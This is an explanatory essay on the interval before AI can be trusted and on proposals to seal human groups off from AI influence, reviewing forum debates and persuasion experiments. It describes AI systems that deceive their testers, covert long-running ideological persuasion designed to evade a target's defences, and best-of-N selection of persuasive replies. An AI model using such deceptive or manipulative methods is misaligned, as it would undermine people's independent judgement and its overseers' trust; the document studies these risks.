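# The dangers of the period before AI is reliably aligned that sealed human groups are meant to address

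## What the interval is and what a sealed human group would be for

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) safety, a sealed human group is a set of people cut off from AI systems, and from messages those systems have shaped, so that others can consult their judgement later. AI systems may become very capable before anyone can be sure that they do what people want. If that happens, they may already have influenced human opinion by the time they can be trusted. People kept apart throughout that period would still hold views that AI had not influenced.

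No programme of this kind appears to exist as of October 2026. The idea is found in one thought experiment and a few exchanges on internet forums, where people mostly raised it to make a point about something else. The dangers that would motivate such a group still deserve attention, because they do not depend on whether anyone forms one.

The interval is the period in which AI systems are capable enough to reshape society but people cannot yet rely on them to act as intended. An AI system is aligned when it reliably tries to do what the people it serves want. The interval would continue even if a system were aligned, as long as nobody could tell it apart from one that was behaving well only temporarily, because nobody could sensibly rely on it. A single aligned system would not end the interval either. Paul Christiano, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI in 2017, pointed out in a forum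 exchange around that time that a system with no bad aims can still do damage through incompetence and can still let through a harmful message written by another system.

The interval could also end sooner for some uses than for others. People might reasonably trust a system to translate a contract years before they trusted it to advise a government. The uses that matter most here are those that affect what people believe and value.

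### Why capability could come before trustworthiness

A developer needs to solve fewer problems to build a powerful system than to build a powerful system that is also aligned. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) name two technical obstacles to alignment. The first is specifying the right objective. If a company trains an assistant to win its users' approval when they need good advice, the assistant will flatter them more as it gets better at its task. The second is designing a system that avoids harmful behaviour even where its objective doesn't match what the designer intended. A company can build a powerful system without solving either problem, because capability only requires that a system be good at pursuing some objective, whether or not it is the right one.

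Jessica Taylor, the lead author of that paper, drew a distinction in a later forum post that suggests one reason why skill might run ahead. She called a task a learning problem if people could score an answer to it on demand with less than about two weeks of labour. Training works by scoring many attempts, so progress should be fastest on tasks that are easy to score. A computer program either passes its tests or fails them, but it is far harder to score whether advice served someone well over ten years, and nobody has a set of correct answers about what humanity should do with its future. Taylor used the distinction to sort out a disagreement about research methods, and applying it to the interval is an inference. Applied that way, it predicts the worrying order of events, in which systems are excellent at checkable work while their quality on questions of value is unknown.

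Testing may not settle whether an AI system is safe. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers could succeed or fail at making AI systems safe and have trouble telling which. Taylor listed as a background assumption of the field that very capable systems would, by default, gather resources and deceive their operators. If so, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, since a deceptive system would also behave well in them. She also listed the assumption that fixing an observed failure tends to leave the underlying problem in place, which would make a long record of repairs less reassuring than it looks.

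Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, argued in the same discussion that aligned systems will be more complex than unaligned ones, and therefore harder to design, code, maintain and secure. He doubted that anyone would find a deep reason why efficient aligned systems are impossible. But he expected them to take longer to build, for many messy reasons, so that untrustworthy systems would be ready first.

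Whether there is an interval at all, and how long it lasts, depends a good deal on whether Dai is right about this. Christiano was looking for a general recipe for turning the products of an AI research programme into a system that was competitive and free of bad aims. He wanted the extra effort to grow more slowly than the programme, so that a project a hundred times larger would need much less than a hundred times the safety work. With such a recipe, trustworthy systems could follow soon after capable ones. Christiano expected the recipe to exist for some research programmes and to be demonstrably out of reach for others.

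In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running collection of brief posts, Dai has since suggested that defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how anyone makes progress at it. He thinks this may take at least several decades, judging by the pace of comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics, though scholars in those fields worked without AI help. The length of the interval affects what a sealed group would be. Sealing a group for two years would be something like sending people on a long expedition. Over thirty years, the group would become a community with schools and a second generation, and many of the people who eventually answer the question would not be those who agreed to go in.

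### Taylor's box

The thought experiment comes from Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. It appears in a comment under her post on why Christiano and several MIRI researchers disagreed about which research to pursue. The post was out by mid-February 2017, when MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentioned it.

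Coherent extrapolated volition is an ambitious proposal for an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on the result. Dai worried that it would take many decades to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to build such a system. Taylor replied with a much cruder plan, in which an AI shuts some people in a secure box with food, housing and whatever else they need. The AI spends the next century accumulating power while keeping the box intact, then asks the people inside for instructions.

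She asked Dai whether this AI's designers would have to solve any deep problems about the nature of philosophy, and whether it would be much less efficient than a paperclip maximizer, the field's stock example of a system that pursues a worthless goal with great skill. The scenario suggests that the answer to both is no. The AI would need a working grasp of what it means to keep people safe, and it would have to wait to ask them about their values, but it would not need a theory of those values. A paperclip maximizer would also spend the century accumulating power, so the two systems would do much the same things, and the only extra work would be looking after the box. Taylor added that the people inside would not have to reach a final view of their values in the time allowed, because they could settle some questions and put off the rest for another hundred years.

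Christiano made the point more precise. He argued that the plan replaces a hard requirement, that the AI can solve philosophical problems, with an easier one, that it understands what it would mean for the people in the box to control the resources it has gathered. He thought the AI would need only a good enough grasp of "box" and "control" to carry out the plan and keep most of the value at stake, so nobody would have to define these terms formally.

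Nobody in the exchange recommended carrying out the proposal. Taylor called it unsatisfying in many ways, for example because only the people in the box survive, and Dai later said he did not consider it a realistic scenario. The proposal serves as an argument about what an AI would have to know. It seems a fairly good argument that a plan could work even if the AI did not know human values, provided that someone preserves the people who could supply that knowledge.

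These are demanding conditions, though. The AI in the story keeps the people in its care unharmed for a century, doesn't interfere with their thinking, asks them an honest question, and then does as they say despite its enormous power. A system that could be relied on to do all this would already be mostly aligned in the sense given above. So for the AI guarding the group, the interval is over before the story begins. The remaining threats are rival AI systems, which might break into the box or send something into it, and the guard's own ignorance of what people want.

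People who tried to seal a group during the interval, by contrast, would have no trustworthy AI to guard it. They would have to rely on walls, staff, laws and money, all controlled by people who were themselves exposed to AI influence every day. They would also have more to keep out, including both hostile messages from rivals and the ordinary AI assistants that the guards, the suppliers and the group's own relatives used at work. Taylor's idea of postponing a question and protecting the people able to answer it still applies, but her reliance on a trustworthy AI to protect them does not.

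In the same discussion, Christiano spoke of an "intermediate period", which is easily confused with the interval but is narrower. He meant the time before anyone can run a human mind on a computer, during which the box would be physically vulnerable. After that, a guard could copy the people inside, compare the copies with each other and move them out of harm's way, much as an AI can protect itself. His term concerns how easy it is to protect a group of people, not whether anyone can trust AI systems in general.

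### What others have wanted from a protected group

Other proposals resemble Taylor's box but give the protected people different tasks. By Dai's account, Christiano proposed in 2012 to place a human in a fairly benign simulated environment and let the results of that person's thinking guide an AI. In his later designs, people worked under time pressure and handled possibly hostile messages from far more intelligent systems. Dai saw these as two ends of a scale of how much outside support, and how kind an environment, people need before one can expect them to work out what they really value. Anyone who thinks people need a great deal of support will find isolation more attractive.

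Another commenter wanted the protected people to be researchers on a very long alignment project. They would have years to think and would be guarded from current risks, perhaps by a limited AI that kept other AI out of their surroundings. The commenter also doubted that shorter deliberation merely gives a rougher version of the same answer. People who think about their values for a day may form different values from people who think for ten years. If so, the values the group arrives at depend partly on who is chosen and how long they stay.

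A third contributor wanted to slow down the world instead of sealing a group away. The proposal was to build the least powerful AI system that could stabilise the overall situation, use it to gain a great deal of time, and let people decide about the future without hurry. This has much the same purpose as Taylor's scenario, but if it worked, there would be little reason to seal anybody away, because all of humanity would get the protected time.

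In a separate forum discussion, a commenter who worried about philosophers becoming corrupt suggested forming twenty groups of them at random, later choosing one group by lot, and waiting thirty years before acting on its conclusions. Someone objected to an earlier version of this suggestion on the grounds that whatever body decides how to use a powerful AI must then be aligned too. The objection also applies to sealed groups, because isolation can protect a group from outside influence but cannot make it wise or reveal whether its members have developed peculiar ideas of their own.

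A sealed group could be meant to rule, or it could serve as a reference point, a body of human judgement not shaped by AI against which other judgements can be compared. In Taylor's story, everyone else is dead and the people in the box inherit everything. In the version that matters for the interval, the rest of humanity carries on outside, and the sealed group is more like the untreated patients in a drug trial. If, after twenty years, the outside world had come to see some practice as obviously fine and the sealed group still found it abhorrent, the difference would be evidence that something had moved opinion outside. It would not show who was right, because the outsiders might have learned something or isolation might have made the insiders rigid. Drug trials deal with a similar problem by assigning patients at random and treating the groups alike in every other respect, which no one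 could do with a sealed community of any size.

### When sealing would make sense

Shutting people away for years imposes a heavy burden, mostly on them. It would make sense only if three conditions all held, though these do not appear as a list in the forum debates.

Sealing a group off can only protect it from harms that reach people through what they read, hear or use. Misleading arguments spread this way, and so does the habit of asking a machine before thinking. Blocking messages would not protect the group from an attack on the power grid. Contact can also be indirect. A letter from someone who has been arguing with a chatbot may repeat the chatbot's best points, so a sealed group has to be cut off from messages shaped by AI as well as from the systems themselves.

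The case for sealing also requires that people already affected either cannot reliably detect the harm or cannot undo it. If they could do both, open debate, warnings and a period for second thoughts would be enough, and would be far less demanding than sealing. Dai observed that people's thinking tends to diverge where they cannot easily check their ideas by experiment or proof, as in politics and religion. People will probably discover a false belief about how much weight a bridge can carry, but they may never discover one about what is worth wanting. The case for sealing is therefore stronger for value judgements than for factual claims that someone can test.

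Someone must also be able and willing to act on the group's answer later. Taylor's scenario assumes this, since the AI asks and then obeys, but in the real world it might be the hardest condition to meet. If AI influence had shifted opinion outside the group, people there would be satisfied with their new views and inclined to see the sealed group as ignorant or quaint. A larger shift would increase the need for the group as a reference point, but it might also make people less willing to listen.

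A sequestered jury satisfies all three conditions on a small scale. In some trials the judge has the jurors stay in a hotel, away from the news and from anyone who might discuss the case with them. Prejudicial coverage would reach them by contact. A juror who has read that the defendant confessed cannot choose to forget it, and may sincerely but wrongly say that it made no difference. The court is also bound to take the verdict seriously. But a jury has advantages that a sealed group would lack. It sits for weeks and considers a narrow question, and a judge whom both sides accept controls what it hears. Jurors also get evidence, under rules that let each side challenge what the other presents. A group that emerged after decades would need a briefing on the world before it could say anything useful about it, and the people who wrote the briefing would be those whose influence the group had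 been avoiding.

### The dangers, and how closely each is tied to isolation

Some of the dangers that a sealed group might address come up in the debate over Taylor's box. The clearest case is manipulation, which is persuasion by a route the person would reject if they saw it clearly. It is hardest to resist when it looks like honest argument, and Dai raised it directly as something a rival AI might try on the people in the box. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can revise it. This is close to what the scenario was designed to avoid, since the AI leaves the large decisions open for a century. Race pressure is the incentive to build or deploy AI sooner than one thinks wise because a rival may do so first. It comes up as a reason the plan might fail, because Dai feared that an AI that waited for slow human deliberation would lose ground to others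 that did not wait.

The link between the remaining dangers and isolation is an inference. Mass persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what very large numbers of people believe or do, whether by honest or dishonest means. The debate about the box concerned an attack on a few protected people, and arguing that a whole population might need a protected sample of itself goes a step further. Epistemic capture is the state in which a population can check its beliefs only against sources that share the same possible error or the same controller. Loss of independent judgement happens when people come to make the same errors as the AI systems or other people they are supposed to check. The last two dangers could arise without an attacker, through millions of people using helpful products in the ordinary way. Isolation might help because people who never used the products cannot have picked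 up the products' mistakes.

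## Mass persuasion by AI systems

Researchers have measured mass persuasion more directly than any other danger that might justify a sealed group. They ask people how far they agree with a statement, let an AI system argue with them for a few minutes, and then ask again. A control group has no conversation or chats about something harmless. The effect of the persuasion is the difference between the two groups, usually expressed in points on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100.

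### How AI could move opinion at scale

Political campaigns have long faced a trade-off between reaching millions of people with adverts and answering people's objections on the doorstep, one household at a time. AI systems could remove much of this trade-off, because they can hold millions of separate conversations cheaply. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost of one chatbot conversation at about five US cents.

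Conversation also persuades better than a written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the figure was 52%. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, and several universities. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned stance from a list of 707. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical version of the set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points.

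A developer can also train a system to persuade during post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has gained general ability from huge amounts of text. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 conversations and the opinion change that followed each one, then trained a separate model to predict from a half-finished conversation how persuasive a given reply would be. The persuading system drafted at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one that scored highest. This raised the effect of two open models, which anyone can download and modify, by 2.3 points on average. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger and more expensive version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, possibly because their draft replies resembled each other, so picking the best one made less difference.

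A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its post-training did. Each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model was associated with a rise in persuasion of about 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed between them, so the comparison doesn't show which part of post-training caused the difference. But it suggests that persuasive ability won't remain limited to the few companies that can afford the largest models.

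Giving models personal data hardly made them more persuasive in the 2025 experiments, though many people expect such data to be the most dangerous ingredient because it lets a system tailor its arguments. The researchers told models what each person thought and why, and in some versions also supplied nine facts such as age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. By contrast, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, and significantly more persuasive once it had a little personal information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that studies of personalisation disagree partly because researchers define and apply it differently. Neither experiment gave models nearly as much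 information as an assistant might gather from two years of someone's letters, searches and questions, so the small effect in 2025 may reflect how little information the models had.

An assistant that someone consults every day could also persuade them gradually. It could mention a consideration on Monday and choose a helpful example on Thursday, and the user might not experience either as persuasion. Chen and colleagues think it very likely that chatbots will become more persuasive as users grow to trust them and become attached to them. The main experiments have all used single conversations or short series of them, so the argument about long-term use rests on plausibility.

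Many separate conversations become mass persuasion only if they push people in the same direction. Human canvassers differ in what they believe, how well they argue and which instructions they ignore. Copies of one model share the same training, so a slant in that training recurs in every conversation, even if nobody intended it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies supplying the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. That would give these companies power even if rival campaigns had equal access to the models.

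### AI against skilled human persuaders

Recent AI systems seem to argue better than ordinary campaigners, though even a system that argued no better would matter if it were cheap enough. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and the rest had a partner who tried by text chat to talk them into one of the answers. The partner was either another participant, who earned money for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice. They chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. But DeepSeek v3, which the researchers tested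 in a follow-up, did not significantly outperform the human persuaders overall, though it was better at misleading people.

Those human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, so in 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI models with experts. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people, 87 of the best performers from a tournament that had started with 1,154 people, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters picked the issues, had three weeks' notice, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still beat them by 4.6 points. They beat the tournament's best performers by 5.6 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the ordinary persuaders by 8.2. The researchers also estimated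 how persuasive each human was individually, and in the first two experiments no one was more persuasive than the AI average.

Practice did not close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back and spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool, which let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose too little to distinguish from chance, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

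AI models lost their persuasive advantage over coached debaters when researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed. Without these limits, the models wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The limits also reduced the models' checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from volume.

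Why AI systems persuade people is less certain than the finding that they do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers seven recent models and two issues, reports that telling a model to supply information did not make it more persuasive overall, and that citing sources or numbers was not strongly linked to shifting opinion. Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's advantage to very confident words such as "completely" and "totally", but the models in the 2026 experiments used fewer such words than their human rivals and were still more persuasive.

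### Whether persuasive systems are less truthful

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models' claims tended to become less accurate as the models became more persuasive. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the claims accurate. The instruction that most increased persuasion was to concentrate on facts and evidence, but it cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o. Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered the accuracy of the open models by about 2 percentage points. In the versions that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

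The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but did not become more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the research for general readers, suggests that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and fall back on weaker material. If so, the inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims, and a system with enough true claims to draw on could be both highly persuasive and accurate.

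The 2026 experiments fit this reading fairly well. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, although all argued the same way. More worryingly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. True and false claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. So persuasion need not reduce accuracy, but audiences seem unable to demand it.

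Liu and colleagues decided in advance when the persuader should mislead, so their experiment cannot show whether skill at persuasion erodes honesty, but it did measure how persuasion affects the listener's accuracy. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Those paired with Claude scored 82.4% when it argued for the correct answers and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders also raised and lowered accuracy, by roughly half to two thirds as much as Claude did.

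Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, looked for unfair methods of persuasion other than lying in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while a comparison group read one-sided information cards. In some conversations the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as false urgency or appeals to fear or guilt. In others they gave it a hidden goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive.

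On public policy, where the researchers counted manipulative tactics, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was not. The extra manipulation usually did not make the model more persuasive. It changed more minds than the cards did in both conditions, and the difference between the conditions was not significant. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with larger ones. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, and that results from India differed from those in the other two countries. They counted manipulative tactics rather than false claims, so the results don't show whether accuracy fell. The results are evidence against the idea that an AI system must manipulate people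 to persuade them, which matters because people can object to manipulation more easily than to an argument.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the same lower college fees as residents. It increased the share of people who agreed by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points remained five weeks later.

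In the longest follow-up, from September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people they had tested five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered, the effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to detect. The researchers had registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, so it deserves a little less weight. Liu and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues recorded answers and choices during or straight after the session, so they measured only immediate effects.

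Repetition might stop the decay, and an assistant in daily use would have far more chances to repeat itself than any advertiser. The little evidence on this comes from the quiz experiment, where Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each further question. The decline was clear only where Claude argued for wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues found no significant decline where it argued for correct ones. People who saw through one of its false arguments followed it less often afterwards, with compliance dropping from 72.6% to 60.5%. A persuader seems to lose its influence if it is often caught lying, but it might keep that influence if it is nearly always right and slanted only on matters nobody can check.

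### The case against alarm

The most practical objection is that a message can't persuade people unless it gets their attention, which experiments pay them to give. Chen and colleagues tried to draw people into conversation with a political chatbot by advertising through Meta, the company that owns Facebook. One advert, which offered a dollar for taking part, reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, a rate of less than 1%. In two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, the same researchers found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. They concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods of persuasion.

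They also estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for video adverts. This comparison favours chatbots because it assumes that they work as well in ordinary life as in a survey, while adverts keep only 1% of their survey effect. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive, and 1% was the lowest answer. Using the median answer of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per voter, and chatbots would cost more than $340 if the same discount applied to them.

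Part of this objection is already out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* reports that the seven newer models it covers outperform standard campaign adverts. More importantly, exposure is a problem mainly for outsiders, who have to bring people to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose assistants every week, sometimes about politics. Whoever controls such an assistant doesn't need to buy attention. Exposure therefore seems to be a real obstacle for a campaign or a foreign government, but it is a much smaller one for an AI company, a government that can give such a company orders, or an assistant whose aims differ from the ones its makers intended.

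When AISI summarised the 2025 experiments, it saw little evidence that people were using AI to persuade maliciously at scale. By autumn 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues could cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold text conversations with voters. It is not clear from these reports how many voters changed their minds as a result.

A deeper objection is that people are hard to persuade. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher McKenna argues that humans evolved to watch for signs that someone is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. He thinks this is one reason propaganda and advertising usually achieve so little, and he doubts that future technology will overcome this wariness. On this view, AI persuasion may never be much more effective than human persuasion.

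*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) gives this view some support. In its experiment, ChatGPT talked with 2,144 people who each held a mistaken belief about economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against the person's own party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, though most of the effect remained. Because the model was correcting mistakes, the warning also made people less likely to accept accurate claims. This kind of vigilance responds to who seems to be speaking, which is a poor guide to whether the claims are right. For text at least, the 2026 comparison with elite debaters also counts against McKenna's view that AI persuasion may never be much more effective than human persuasion.

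McKenna sees a danger even if AI systems gave only genuine arguments and persuaded no better than people do. They could produce so many that a few powerful companies dominated the supply of arguments that everyone else reasons from. This worry is partly about who controls people's sources of information, and it would remain even if each conversation had a small effect.

A third reason for doubt is that people who change their answers on a survey may not change what they do. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave participants a £1 bonus, which they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence. But when the researchers gave people another £1 four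 and a half months later, they could detect no effect from either. In the public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, talking to the model made people more willing to sign a petition but did not significantly change whether they gave money.

It seems that a conversation can change what people do when the action is easy and immediate, but there is no comparable evidence about changing career, leaving a church or giving up a friendship. Much political power depends on easy actions such as voting. Because a vote happens on a fixed date, an effect that fades within six months can still decide an election held next week. The people who oversee AI systems can also be persuaded, and changing a few of their decisions could matter more than changing many votes.

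### From one conversation to a whole population

The shift in a population's average opinion is the share of people reached, times the average immediate shift among them, times the share of that shift that lasts. The numbers in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. If a system reaches 20% of people, moves their opinions by an average of 10 points, and half of that shift lasts, the population's average opinion moves by 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 = 1 point.

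| Illustration | People reached | Immediate shift | Share that lasts | Shift in average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 10 points | half | 1 point |
| More persuasive conversations | 20% | 16 points | half | 1.6 points |
| No fading | 20% | 10 points | all | 2 points |
| Wider reach | 80% | 10 points | half | 4 points |

The 16-point figure is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 for a system that combined the most persuasive features they tested. The starting case uses a high estimate of how long effects last. In the September 2026 follow-up, the effect was 12.9 points, and about 15% of it lasted. With those values, the same reach gives a shift of only 0.4 points.

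More capable AI would probably change reach the most. A better model is somewhat more persuasive, but it is also useful for more things. People who start by asking it to fix a spreadsheet may go on to ask about a diagnosis, a school and an election, and each question is a chance to influence them that nobody had to pay for. Frequent use could also help the effects last, because later conversations can reinforce them. But the average shift would probably fall as reach widened, because people who would never volunteer for a political discussion may be harder to persuade, and a passing remark in an answer about school fees will do less than fifteen minutes of determined argument.

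A one-point shift in opinion matters more when everybody shifts in the same direction. If two rival campaigns each reach half the population and move their listeners by 10 points in opposite directions, many individuals change their minds and may become more polarised, but average opinion stays the same. If one widely used system instead moves everybody by one point in the same direction, the average moves too, and the changes add up if the effect lasts and the system repeats it every year. The number of votes this changes depends on how many people were near the middle to begin with. If one voter in a hundred switches sides, the gap between two candidates changes by two percentage points, which is enough to decide some elections.

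A shift that affects everybody is also hard to notice. These experiments measure every effect by comparing people who talked to a persuasive AI with a control group who did not. If nearly everyone uses similar systems, society has no control group, and a slow drift in opinion looks just like people making up their own minds. For mass persuasion, perhaps the strongest reason to seal a group is to provide a reference point. This reason applies whenever the influence is widespread and pushes people in the same direction.

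Some arguments for isolation assume an AI system so persuasive that anyone who hears it will give in. Nobody has observed this. In the first two 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a stance supported it after talking to an AI model. When Claude argued for the wrong answer in the quiz, people followed it less than half the time. But these experiments do not establish an upper limit on persuasion, because they tested text conversations between strangers, mostly under 15 minutes long, with models available up to May 2026, and ethics committees would not allow anyone to test the most harmful uses. A far more capable system with years of access to the same person might be much more persuasive.

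## Manipulation that looks like honest argument

An AI system could gradually persuade someone entirely through ordinary, reasonable-sounding conversation, and both the person and any observers might be unable to identify the moment when something went wrong. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called the evidence that AI systems out-persuade human experts definitive. But that evidence shows how far people were persuaded, not whether they had good reason to be.

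There would be little need for sealed groups if people, or AI systems working for them, could reliably tell manipulation from honest argument and filter it out. In the comments under Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about whether such a defence could work. In the story, alignment proves somewhat harder than Christiano expected and the outcome is worse, although society handles AI more competently than he expected. Most people in it seemed to avoid hostile messages, and Dai asked how they managed this without retreating into an "info bubble" with trusted people and AI systems and blocking all outside communication. Such a bubble would resemble a sealed group, except that its members would keep their own AI systems.

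### An attack made of ordinary conversation

Dai asked Christiano to imagine an attacker who tells an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, possibly for a very long time. The assistant tries to make him adopt some religion, ideology or moral theory and spread it to his friends, while minimising the risk that his defences flag the messages. Christiano would see only an acquaintance who liked talking about various things, including right and wrong.

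Christiano had been thinking of cruder attacks. He suggested that if a message would lead someone to a false belief, their AI could explain the error, and if it contained a threat, the AI could help them carry out their preferred policy on threats. Dai's attack may also depend on a false claim, but the claim is philosophical, and neither the target nor the target's AI can find the mistake in it.

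Suppose the attacker wants to convince someone that the interests of future generations do not matter. The attacker might argue from the premise that nobody can wrong a person who does not yet exist. Philosophers have debated premises like this for decades, and some people sincerely accept them. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, and the target could hear the same argument from an honest friend.

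### Christiano's case for defending people where they are

Filtering was the smaller part of Christiano's answer. He expected people in such a world to ignore most messages from strangers, because there would be an enormous number of them and human attention would be very valuable. People could usually avoid information from attackers, much as they mostly avoid places today where strangers might shoot at them. Strangers who wanted a hearing would put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. Attacks would then cost attackers something even if defenders caught only a few, or noticed them only afterwards.

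He also expected some people to be more careful than others. The most easily manipulated would in effect stop influencing the future during this period, though he thought many would regain a say later, for instance through states that still cared about their welfare. This would be a considerable loss for the people affected, and they would not have chosen it.

Deposits and liability work only if someone can eventually show that harm occurred. Unlike a fraud victim, who can point to the missing money, a victim of Dai's attack sincerely holds the new view and would testify in the attacker's favour. So filtering has to be the main defence against this attack, although Christiano gave it a small part in his overall answer.

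Christiano argued for filtering on the grounds that attack and defence require similar skill. Automated systems would look at most messages first and tell the recipient what effect the sender intended. If an attacker can predict that a message will make the recipient do something for a reason they would reject, an equally capable defender can predict it too. The clearest case is an attacker who writes many messages and picks the one most likely to work, since the defender can run the same assessment on the message that arrives. Christiano compared the situation to computer security. He thought civilisation might be unable to cope with the problem, though it did not seem to him particularly hard in principle.

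He later put the argument in the form of a small model with three quantities:

- X is the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation.
- X' is the judgement the person actually reaches, in a society where attackers can send them messages.
- X'' is the defending AI's best estimate of X, and the AI acts on it.

An attacker sends a message, M, to distort X', hoping that X'' will move too. Christiano claimed that if the defender knows what the attacker knows, the attacker cannot push X'' in any direction the attacker can predict.

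This follows from a general property of good estimates. Let I stand for everything the attacker knows when choosing the message. A defender who also has I, and who reasons correctly, sets X'' to the expected value of X given I, the message M and the observed judgement X'. Averaged over everything that might happen after the message, that estimate must equal what the defender expected beforehand:

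E[X'' | I] = E[X | I]

The message M does not appear on the right-hand side, because sending it does not change X, which is what the person would conclude under ideal conditions. If the attacker could predict that X'' would rise, the defender could have predicted it too and would already have raised the estimate.

Suppose X is a person's support for some policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and the defender's estimate is 50. The attacker sends a message that both sides know will raise the person's stated support by 20 points. If the person then reports 72, the defender subtracts 20 and treats the report as 52. The attacker could not know whether the corrected figure would be above or below 50. A much stronger message might leave everyone at about 90, whatever they thought before. The report would then contain no information about X, so the defender would keep the estimate of 50.

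The model protects the AI's actions from manipulation, but not the person's own mind. The person in the example still supports the policy at 72, and will vote and talk to friends accordingly, while their AI acts as if they supported it at 52. The defence therefore works only if the AI may overrule what its user sincerely says.

Christiano conceded that reality is more complicated. Nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation, so nobody can say exactly what X is. An AI that accepts correction also defers to people quite differently from one that merely treats their judgement as evidence about X. An assistant that discounted its user's instructions whenever it suspected outside influence would be hard to correct if its suspicions were wrong. Other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, and an attacker may know things about those people that the defender does not. Christiano first guessed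 that Dai was worried about the definition or about deference, but came to think that Dai's concern was this gap in knowledge.

### Choosing the best of eight honest replies

The attacker will always know some things the defender doesn't, including what else the attacker could have said. Christiano considered an attacker who drafts a few things a human might plausibly say and sends whichever most advances the desired conclusion. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much this could achieve.

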